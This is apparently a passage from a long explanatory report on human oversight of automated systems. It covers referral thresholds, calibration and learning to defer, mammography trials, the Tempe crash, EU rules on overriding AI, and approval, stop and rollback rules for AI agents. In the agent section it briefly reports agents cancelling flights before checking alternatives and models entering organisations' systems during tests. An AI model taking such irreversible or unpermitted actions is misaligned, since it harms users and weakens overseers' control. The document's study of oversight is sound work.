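*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers and a penalty of 0.2 for each referral. The system answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" if it is below 0.2, and refers everything in between. The more likely of two answers always has a probability of at least 0.5, so referral is never worthwhile if the penalty is 0.5 or more.

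In this version, all errors count equally, but on the sepsis ward a missed infection is much worse than a needless check. Suppose that a missed infection does 1 unit of harm, that checking an infant does 0.01 units (an illustrative figure), and that a check always finds the infection. If the probability of infection is q, the expected harm is q without an alarm and 0.01 with one, so the alarm should sound whenever q is above 1%. That could easily mean more than the three alarms a day that Van den Berg's team allowed.

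### Whether the probabilities can be trusted

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which is impossible in practice, according to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018). But a team can check whether a model is *calibrated*, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the answers a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are correct. Testers group past cases by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The sepsis model would probably fail this test without the correction for the high share of infected infants in its training data.

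Calibration is an average, so it can hide poor performance on one group. Suppose a model is 95% confident in each of 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. It is perfectly calibrated overall. But if 60 of the cases are very premature infants and they account for 30 of the errors, the model is right about these infants only half the time. A rule that refers cases below 90% confidence to a person would refer none of them.

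*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, with a guarantee of how often the set contains the right answer. The team sets aside cases with known outcomes that the model did not train on. For each case, it calculates 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true outcome. With 99 such cases and a target of 90%, the team takes the 90th smallest result, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. Suppose that result is 0.70. The set for a new infant then includes every outcome with a probability of at least 0.30. If an infant has a 15% probability of infection, the set contains only "uninfected". If the probability is 40%, the set contains both outcomes, so the system refers the case to a person.

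The set will contain the true outcome at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is, if the new cases are *exchangeable* with those set aside. Roughly, this means that they all come from the same population and their order makes no difference, which is no longer true when the data drift.

The guarantee also limits the error rate across all cases together, not the rate among the cases that the system decides. A set with both outcomes cannot be wrong, so all the errors fall on the other cases. If 600 of 1,000 infants get both outcomes, the 100 errors that a 90% guarantee allows could all be among the remaining 400, an error rate of 25%. If only 1% of infants are infected, a system that always answers "uninfected" easily meets the same guarantee. A team can avoid this by calculating a separate limit for each outcome, but it needs data from enough infected infants.

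### Errors that nobody sees

Referring more cases to people usually lowers the error rate among the cases the system still decides, but people then have more cases to decide. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and 30 of those errors are in the 100 cases where it is least confident. People decide these 100 cases instead and get 10 wrong. In the last row of the table, people also decide the next 200 cases. The model would get 12 of these wrong, while people get 20 wrong, again 10%. All the numbers are illustrative.

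| Cases referred | Model's errors in the cases it decides | People's errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 of 1,000 (5.0%) | 0 | 50 |
| 100 | 20 of 900 (2.2%) | 10 | 30 |
| 300 | 8 of 700 (1.1%) | 30 | 38 |

Raising referrals from 100 to 300 halves the model's error rate but increases total errors, because people make 20 errors on the additional cases, where the model would have made 12. People may do better on easier cases, but the organisation would have to measure this.

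With 100 referrals, 30 errors remain, 20 of them in the 900 cases that nobody reviews. Those 20 would remain even if people decided all 100 referred cases correctly. Better calibration would not necessarily help either, because a perfectly calibrated model with an average confidence of 97.8% in those 900 cases would still make about 20 errors. Its confidence shows roughly how many errors to expect, but not which cases they are in. The infections that the sepsis alarm misses are errors of this kind, and the published simulation suggests that such errors are common.

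One remedy is *random review*, in which people also check a random sample of the confident cases. A sample of 90 out of the 900 would contain two errors on average, and none about 12% of the time. Random review prevents little harm directly, but it measures how often the confident answers are wrong. After ten such batches, reviewers who recognised every error would have found about 20 in 900 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.4% to 3.4% for the error rate.

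*Rule-based referral* sends certain cases to a person however confident the model is. A hospital might refer all infants born before 25 weeks, or any group on which the model did poorly in tests. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes such a rule in the ScreenTrustCAD study, where every examination above a preset risk score went to a joint discussion, even if no radiologist had flagged it.

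Suppose 12 of the 20 unseen errors are in a group of 60 cases. If people decided all 60 with a 10% error rate, they would make 6 errors instead of the model's 12. A random sample of 60 would contain only one or two of the 20 errors. But a rule helps only with weaknesses someone has thought of, so the hospital would still need random review to find others.

### Learning when a person would do better

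Chow's rule with a fixed threshold doesn't account for people being better at some cases than at others. In *learning to defer*, the system refers a case when the person is more likely than the model to be right. Suppose the model is 70% likely to be right about one infant and the clinician 60%. Chow's rule with a threshold of 80% would refer this case, but learning to defer would leave it to the model. If the model is 90% likely to be right about another infant and the clinician 97%, Chow's rule would leave the case to the model, while learning to defer would refer it.

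Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) proposed this approach in *Predict Responsibly*. They trained models to take account of the decisions that a person would make, including that person's biases, and found that the combined decisions could become both more accurate and fairer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, supplied a training method with a mathematical guarantee. They treat "defer" as one more possible answer. For each training case, the model receives the penalty

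−log q(true answer) − a × log q(defer)

Here q is the share of the model's total score that goes to each option, and a is 1 if the person got the case right and 0 otherwise. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the scores become proportional to the probability of each answer and the probability that the person is right. For the infant, where the model has a 70% chance of being right and the clinician 60%, the scores would be in the ratio 0.70 to 0.30 to 0.60, so the system would keep the case rather than send it to the clinician.

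The method needs records of what people decided in many past cases. A model trained on one team's decisions may refer the wrong cases after several of its experienced nurses leave. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method that works when some expert decisions are missing and controls how much work each expert receives.

All these rules are limited by how much time reviewers have. At three minutes each, 100 referrals take five hours. If a new monitor makes the model less confident and referrals rise to 250, they take 12.5 hours. *Abstaining Classification* describes a method that minimises the cost of errors while keeping the share of referrals below a set limit. With such a limit, a team that knows how good its reviewers are should refer the cases where reviewers would improve most on the model.

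With a fixed threshold for referral, the reviewers' workload varies from day to day. A fixed limit on referrals caps the workload, but the risk then varies, because on a bad day there will be more doubtful cases than the limit allows. The hospital has to decide in advance what happens to the excess cases, which on the sepsis ward cannot wait in a queue until morning.

### Evidence from breast cancer screening

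Some of the best evidence on referral comes from breast cancer screening. Most mammograms (breast X-rays) show no cancer, but in European programmes two radiologists normally read each one. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could help decide which mammograms need a second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading.

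*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which a commercial program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored below 10, and two read those that scored 10. For examinations scoring 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists could display after first reading the images without the marks. When the software failed to analyse an examination, as happened for 342 women, the examination went to standard reading.

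Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after screening has found nothing, either between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports how many there were.

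| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. The interval cancer rate was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which met the trial's goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more. There were fewer missed cancers, as in Lund University's headline, but chance could explain the difference.

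The AI-supported group had 76 more cancers detected at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have appeared within two years. Finding them early may have helped many of these women, but some of the cancers might never have caused illness. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the trial did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The trial also took place in one country, with one AI program and one make of mammography machine. It cannot separate the effect of choosing who gets a second reading from the effect of the marks on the images. Many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to introduce the method.

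A radiologist read every examination in MASAI, so none went unseen because of a low score, although a low score might make a radiologist less attentive. By contrast, the AI strategy in a trial in Córdoba, Spain, classified 19,917 of 31,301 examinations as normal without any human reading, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Every examination also had standard double reading, so the researchers could compare both strategies on the same women.

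The AI strategy found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for standard reading, and reduced the number of readings by 64%. But it also raised the share of women recalled from 4.8% to 5.5%, which was above the trial's limit. Eleven cancers were in examinations that the AI classified as normal. The researchers knew about these 11 only because radiologists had also read the images without AI, and in routine use no one would have read those examinations.

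Randomly reviewing examinations that the AI cleared would be a weak safeguard. The 11 missed cancers amount to about one in 1,800 of those examinations, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about 58% of the time. Sending all tomosynthesis examinations, which build up a three-dimensional image, to radiologists might do better, since nine of the 11 cancers were in that group. But radiologists would then have to read 45% of the programme's examinations, whatever their score. A health service might reasonably accept the 11 missed cancers in exchange for 30 more detected overall, as long as it also counts the additional recalls.

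Software can also prompt people to reconsider their own decisions. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, the software displayed an alert. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. In the same group, radiologists found 20 cancers among examinations that the AI had tagged as normal.

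The comparison of 204 with 20 favours the AI, but the study could not count cancers that both the radiologists and the AI missed. Radiologists also spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal, against 30 on unclassified ones, so they may have overlooked some cancers in the normal group. Because radiologists chose when to use the software, the study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

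Some cancers are hard for both radiologists and software to detect. In Norwegian data, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that a newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers detected at screening, compared with 87.1% for an older one. Both versions gave that score to only about 45% of the interval cancers, which radiologists had failed to detect at screening. A second reading reserved for top scores would therefore miss more than half of the interval cancers.

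For such cases, a different test may be more useful than another reader. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustMRI trial, in which researchers invited women whose mammograms looked normal but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%. They then randomly assigned participants to have an MRI scan or not. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as common among the women who had the scan as among those who did not.

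### Whether AI agents know when to ask

An AI agent may need information or permission from a person at any of the many decisions it makes during a task. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice when information is missing. The researchers introduced three to five gaps into each of 300 programming and database tasks, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Agents could question a simulated person, which gave the missing information only if the question addressed one of the gaps.

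With all the information, the four models completed 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide what to ask, they completed 5% to 39%. On the programming tasks, their success rate fell from 67–85% to 1–9%.

These falls make it look as if the agents asked less often than they did, because a task could succeed only if the agent resolved every gap. The best model on the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6, resolved 61% of the gaps. If an agent had a 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps independently, it would resolve all four in a single attempt only 14% of the time. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions. It completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and database work, so at least part of the skill can be taught.

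Asking too late can be as harmful as not asking. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair, but a single change in the other means it should refuse or ask. An agent that always acts, or always refuses, gets no pairs right, and one that chooses at random gets at most 25%. The best of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5%, and 13 got less than half. Some agents cancelled a flight before checking whether they could book another, then told the user about the problem. Newer models have since replaced the best ones in both studies and may do better, but Liu and colleagues found that the ability to complete tasks was largely separate from the ability to recognise when to stop.

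*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that in ordinary use, Claude Code, the company's programming agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not have stopped at the right moments. These counts also leave out times when the agent should have asked but didn't, just as a count of referrals leaves out a model's confident errors.

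A rule can refer cases to a person without relying on the agent to recognise its own uncertainty. For example, a developer could require a person to approve any action that cannot be undone, such as cancelling a booking or emailing a customer. In Anthropic's sample of about a million actions by agents using its models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, so this rule would rarely interrupt most work. But Anthropic's model Claude classified the actions, and nearly half of them were in software engineering, where people can usually reverse a change. An agent that writes to customers all day would need approval for almost everything it did, and its reviewers would soon run out of time.

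## Building the means to override or stop a system

Sending a case to a person helps only if that person can still change the outcome. To *override* a system is to replace, reverse or reject its output or action. A person needs information, permission, time and a working control to do this. An organisation also needs a way to stop the whole system and a plan for what people will do while it is off.

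### Three ways to oversee a system

One way is to have a person *approve each decision* before it takes effect. This gives close control over individual cases, but each one takes time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's marks for 82 students' answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Approval also covers only the decisions that reach a person, and none did on the quiet night.

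A person can instead *monitor the system and intervene* when something looks wrong. For example, someone whose insulin pump adjusts doses automatically can switch off the automation at any time. This takes less work than approving every dose, but the person has to notice the problem, which may come after weeks without any.

*Reviewing aggregate behaviour* means looking for patterns across many past cases. Anthropic did this when it searched old test transcripts. The search came too late to protect the organisations whose systems the models had entered, but it let the company change later tests.

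Most systems need a combination of these. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for planning that combination. It separates the *task layer*, where people and the AI system do the work, from the *oversight layer*, where people monitor and intervene in that work. It divides oversight into three kinds, which for the sepsis alarm might look like this.

| Oversight | Who does it | What they watch | What they can change |
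|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The nurse and physician on duty | The infant, the score and the time of the last valid reading | The care of this infant |
| Systemic | The developers and a senior physician | Missed infections, false alarms and drift over weeks or months | The threshold, the model or the ward's procedures |
| Compliance | The hospital's compliance officer | Incident reports and audit records | Whether the ward may go on using the alarm |

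The same person can work in both layers. A nurse who uses the alarm also oversees it, and needs time for both jobs.

Gaube and colleagues describe three goals of oversight, each more demanding than the last. In a *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, such as when the data feed stops. *Error detection* means recognising a wrong output while the system seems to be working. *Synergy* means the person and system together do better than either alone. A ward cannot assume it will achieve synergy. In the earlier illustrative fault tree, a weak alarm made clinicians less watchful and left more infants untreated than no alarm did.

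The framework came out of a research seminar in 2025, and Gaube and colleagues tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical scans. In the hiring example, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The framework therefore seems useful for finding gaps on paper, but nobody has yet measured whether organisations that use it cause less harm.

### An override from signal to record

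Suppose the nurse on the quiet night notices that the infant's breathing has become worse, although no alarm has sounded. To override the system, the nurse first needs a *signal* that it may be wrong, which here is the infant's breathing. If the clip had slipped off, the signal would be the time of the last valid reading on the screen. Gaube and colleagues point out that such signals may be hidden, late or scattered across several systems, and that people can overlook them even when they are visible.

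The nurse also needs enough *understanding* to know that when the system gives no alert, this is only weak evidence against sepsis and so no reason to wait.

*Authority* means the nurse may order a blood culture, or wake a physician, without having to justify disagreeing with the software. The ward's rules should name who acts and who takes over if that person is busy.

Overriding the system's output should be about as easy as accepting it. If staff can dismiss an alarm with one click but have to fill in a long form to order a culture despite a low score, they will probably order fewer cultures.

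The action must then have an *effect*. The laboratory has to receive the sample, and the software must not undo the nurse's decision. The alarm recalculates its score every hour, so a screen that sorts infants by risk could move this infant back to the bottom of the list before the culture result is ready. An override should last until a person ends it or a time the ward has set.

Finally, a *record* should include the score, the nurse's reason, the action and the result of the culture. If staff override the system 30 times in a month when it has given no alert, and six of those infants turn out to have sepsis (illustrative numbers), the developers learn of six cases the system missed. They learn nothing about the infants for whom a nurse should have overridden the system but did not.

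The override fails if any of the five steps before the record fails. If each step succeeds 95% of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded (also an illustrative figure), the override works only 77% of the time (0.95^5).

Faas and colleagues cite four conditions for an effective overseer. Two match these steps, namely the power to change the outcome and enough knowledge to see when to use it. The others are self-control, which a nurse may lack at the end of a long shift, and the intention to do the job properly. A better screen helps little when staff are exhausted or when their manager rewards them for accepting outputs quickly.

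### The time budget

An override can succeed at every step and still come too late. To prevent harm, it has to satisfy

detection + decision + execution < time until harm

Execution includes the time the action needs to take effect. Suppose doctors want infants to receive antibiotics within three hours of the first signs of sepsis (the numbers are illustrative). The nurse may take 60 minutes to notice the signs, the physician 45 minutes to arrive and decide, and the staff 40 minutes to take the culture and start the drug. That totals 145 minutes and leaves 35 to spare. If the nurse waits up to an hour for the next score before calling, the total rises to as much as 205 minutes and treatment may start 25 minutes late. The ward should calculate with its slowest plausible times, because a budget based on averages will fail on busy nights.

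### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An experimental automated system was driving the modified Volvo, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the case in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

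According to the NTSB, the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and with each switch it discarded the history of her movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Its design then suppressed braking for one second, partly to avoid hard braking after false alarms and partly to let the operator take control. But it alerted the operator only at the end of that second, 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

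A rough timing estimate shows how little that alert could do. At 44 miles per hour, the car needed about 21 metres to stop under the hardest braking that it and the road allowed. Without braking, it would cover that distance in 1.1 seconds, so the operator had to be braking at least 1.1 seconds before the impact to stop in time. The table ignores the car's slight slowing before the crash.

| Possible signal to the operator | Seconds before impact | Seconds left to react |
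|---|---|---|
| Seeing the woman once the car had left a curve | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Volvo's own collision warning, in a simulation | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| An alert as soon as the system recognised the emergency | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| The alert that the system gave | 0.2 | None |

The system's warning was useless, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond without it. That would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and spent about a third of the drive looking down. The NTSB called this distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people watch a system less closely because it seldom fails.

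Uber had relied on this one person after removing other safeguards. About five months earlier, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the videos. It had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking during automated driving, because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

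After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that raise an alert when the operator looks away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's systems active and phased out the one-second suppression of braking. These changes make safety depend less on one person's attention.

### What a safe stop looks like

A *safe state* is a condition in which a stopped or degraded system does no serious harm. For a car, this is often a standstill out of the way of traffic. Aircraft cannot stop in the air, so for air traffic control, Gaube and colleagues describe backup systems that do just enough for every aircraft to land safely as soon as possible. A person with diabetes who switches off automated insulin delivery still needs insulin, so they have to be able to dose it by hand.

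Switching off the sepsis alarm could do harm, even though the alarm gives no drugs and moves no machinery. The evidence comes from a different system, the HeRO score, which uses an infant's heart rate to estimate how far the risk of sepsis in the next 24 hours has risen. *Heart rate analysis in neonatal sepsis* reports a randomised trial of the score with 3,003 preterm infants of very low birth weight in nine intensive care units. Showing the score to staff reduced sepsis-associated mortality from 20% to 12%. According to *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine*, the trial used no alarms, thresholds or required actions, so the display alone reduced mortality. A ward that switched off such a display could lose that benefit. The Dutch alarm has not had a comparable trial, and nobody knows whether it would help as much.

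Staff who rely on an alarm may also be worse off when it stops than if they had never had it. Suppose, for illustration, that clinicians leave 50% of infected infants untreated when the alarm stops without their knowledge, but only 20% when they know it is off and return to their old habits. A safe state for the ward therefore means that the alarm is off, everyone knows it, and somebody has started extra checks.

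Whatever the safe state is, a stop mechanism must not depend on the cooperation of the system it stops.

### When nobody responds

Designers have to choose what a system does when a person doesn't answer its request. For AI agents, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests repeating the request, proceeding with a safe default or ending the task cleanly. The right choice depends on how much harm a delay would do. A payment can usually wait until morning, but if a nurse doesn't answer an alarm about a sick infant within a few minutes, the software should alert a second nurse and then the physician.

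Uber's car had a poor default for when the operator did not respond. If the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the system sounded its alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, and it would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. Uber changed this after the crash. The old design handled planned handovers better. When the car was about to leave its mapped area, the system alerted the operator early, then sounded another alert and began to slow the car if the operator had not taken over.

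Designers can also give people time to stop an action by delaying it. If software holds outgoing letters before sending them, a person can still cancel a bad one. Suppose an overseer checks the queue every 15 minutes and needs three minutes to read a letter and cancel it. A hold of 18 minutes would always be long enough. With a hold of 10 minutes, the overseer could stop only the letters that arrive in the last seven minutes before a check, which is 7/15, or about 47%, of all letters.

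Making an action reversible has a similar effect, because the overseer can correct it afterwards. For instance, software can move a file to an archive for 30 days instead of deleting it. Reversibility does not help when the harm is immediate, as when a letter reveals a diagnosis to the wrong family.

### Fallback procedures and drills

A *fallback procedure* sets out who does the system's work while it is off. On the sepsis ward, it might require a nurse to check every infant for signs of infection each hour. If the ward has 20 infants and each check takes five minutes (illustrative numbers), this adds 100 minutes of work an hour, more than one nurse can do. A hospital that cannot find the extra staff cannot carry out the procedure. The procedure should also specify who may switch the alarm back on, and require staff to look for infections that began while it was off.

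Drills show whether people can carry out the procedure. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring whether people detect the problem, how well and how fast they intervene, how much mental load they carry, and whether the system recovers. A hospital could cut the data feed of a simulated infant during a night shift and time how long staff take to notice. The hospital would need to repeat the drill regularly, since Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI can erode the skills people need to oversee it. After the crash, Uber expanded its training to include practice in emergency manoeuvres and in communication between the two operators.

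### What Article 14 requires

European law will make much of this compulsory for high-risk AI systems once the AI Act's postponed requirements begin to apply. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current text, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them during use. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can and cannot do, monitor it and interpret its output. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure so that it halts in a safe state. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

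A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, unless the system is used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum and this requirement is disproportionate under the law.

Article 26 places duties on the deployer, which would be the hospital in the case of the sepsis alarm. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The provider can supply a screen that shows when the last reading arrived, but only the hospital can provide enough staff for the hourly checks and authorize a nurse to order a culture.

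Article 14 requires measures that suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, but it sets no minimum time for a person to react. Uber's test car had a red knob that switched off automated driving at once, and the operator could also take over by braking or steering. The car would have passed a checklist that required only a stop control. Gaube and colleagues note that regulators will find it hard to test whether oversight meets such requirements. A drill that tests whether a person can intervene within a measured time budget would be better evidence than proof that a stop button exists.

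### The right to a human decision

In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that organisations planning human oversight can learn from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that are based *solely* on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

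The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee confirm whatever the software produces. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, people might be unable to get an explanation, because the bank does not know how the agency calculated the score.

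The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no *meaningful human involvement* in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The Act allows solely automated decisions more widely than the GDPR does, provided people can contest them and obtain human intervention. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

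Both approaches depend on what the person contributes, and a job title is weak evidence of that. An employee who confirms 400 loan refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which may be too short to read an applicant's file. On the sepsis ward, a physician who examines the infant before deciding is clearly involved. If a rule required antibiotics after every alarm, it would be much harder to argue that the physician was involved, even if they signed every prescription.

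The two kinds of law also cover different situations, so an organisation could comply with one and breach the other. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems even if a person makes every final decision. The GDPR's rule can apply to a simple program that the AI Act does not cover, but only if the program processes personal data and its decisions have serious effects.

### Which agent actions need approval

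AI agents make approval harder because one task can involve hundreds of actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that people cannot approve every action in long, complex tasks. It recommends choosing which actions need approval based on their risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and adding monitoring and batch review.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends everything else to a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* adds a middle group of actions, which the agent takes at once but reports to a person who can undo them. The rules for an agent that does office work in a hospital might be as follows.

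| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Search the ward's guidelines | Allow |
| Edit a document whose earlier versions are saved | Allow, notify a person and offer an undo button |
| Send a letter to parents or delete records | Wait for approval |
| Switch off its own activity log | Always block |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts sending an email in the middle group, as an action users can recover from. That is doubtful, because the sender usually cannot take back an email once the recipient has read it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) is more cautious. It groups messages to outsiders with deletions, money transfers and permission changes, and recommends explicit rules for all of them. A short delay before sending would make it safer to keep routine messages in the middle group.

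Rules for single actions can miss harm that builds up. An agent that may refund up to €20 without approval could pay out €10,000 in 500 refunds. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) therefore describes three ways to trigger a review. A fixed rule can require one, the agent can ask for one when it is uncertain, or the software that coordinates the agents can request one when costs accumulate or behaviour becomes unusual. The rules and the coordinating software matter because agents often fail to recognise when they should ask.

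*The Hitchhiker's Guide* also suggests automatically approving a type of action if users have always approved it. This could turn a habit of clicking "yes" into a permanent permission. The Singapore Consensus would relax approval only on evidence of how the agent has performed, which is safer. Even if reviewers would have noticed any errors, 300 approvals without one would show only that the error rate is probably below about 1%. That rate may be acceptable for filing documents but not for deleting patients' records.

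### What the approver must see

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, an approval request should show the proposed action, the agent's reason for it, what will change and how to undo it. The software should use the command itself to work out what will change, because the agent's description may be wrong. "Clean up old monitor files" sounds routine, but an approver would hesitate if the screen also showed that the command would delete 14,000 files that have no backup.

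*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes between a model's output, an agent's decision and the agent's action. Approval has to apply to the action. If a person approves the deletion of one folder and the agent then changes the command to include a second, the software should require a new approval. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* recommends a preview of the whole plan, which can help the approver understand how the steps fit together. Risky steps still need their own approval, since the agent may change its plan.

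The request also has to come before any irreversible action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that if the agent asks afterward, the person has only been notified and has no control.

### Interrupting an agent and undoing its work

People need to be able to pause an agent between approvals, but a badly timed stop can do damage. Whether the agent can stop safely depends on the order of its steps. Suppose an agent is moving a ward's old sensor readings to a new database. If it deletes each batch from the old database before copying it, a stop between the two steps loses data. If it instead copies each batch and checks the copy before deleting the original, a person can stop it at any point without losing any readings.

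Stopping an agent must also stop everything it has started. The agent may have passed work to other agents, scheduled a job for midnight or left a program running on another computer. The operators should be able to cancel all of these and withdraw the agent's access to data and tools. The Singapore Consensus makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for overseeing the whole chain, including when it crosses from one organisation to another.

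To undo an agent's work, people need a log of every action and its result, and copies of the data saved before each change. They generally have to reverse the steps from last to first, since later steps may depend on earlier ones. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work for agents that act autonomously, especially if their actions are irreversible. In the hospital, staff could restore a deleted appointment, but if the agent had sent a parent the wrong letter, they could only send a correction. A team can find such gaps before release by running the agent on a copy of the data, interrupting it after each step, and trying to restore everything it changed.

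## How often human reviewers catch errors

A person with the power to override a system may still approve its mistakes, and may also reject outputs that were correct. If a system errs at a rate e, and reviewers correct a share h of its errors but spoil a share f of its correct outputs, the error rate after review is

e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

Suppose, for illustration, that a system errs in 5% of cases, and that reviewers correct half of its errors and spoil 3% of its correct outputs. The error rate after review is 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0535, or 5.35%. In 1,000 cases, the reviewers would remove 25 errors and add 28 or 29, so the review would slightly increase the total number of errors.

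Review reduces the number of errors only if eh is greater than (1 − e)f. With a 5% error rate, there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so reviewers who spoil even a small share of the correct outputs add many errors. The table shows how the same reviewers would affect a worse system and a better one.

| System's error rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.35% |
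| 1% | 3.47% |

These reviewers help only when the system is wrong in more than about 5.7% of cases. Installing a better model could therefore make a useful review step harmful, even if the reviewers work as they did before.

The formula counts all errors equally, although some are often more serious than others. If the 25 corrected errors were missed infections and the new ones were needless blood tests, the review would be worth having in a neonatal ward. An organisation can account for this by weighting each kind of error separately. It also has to measure h and f while people are using the system, because clinicians' accuracy may be very different when they work alone.

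### Experiments with wrong advice

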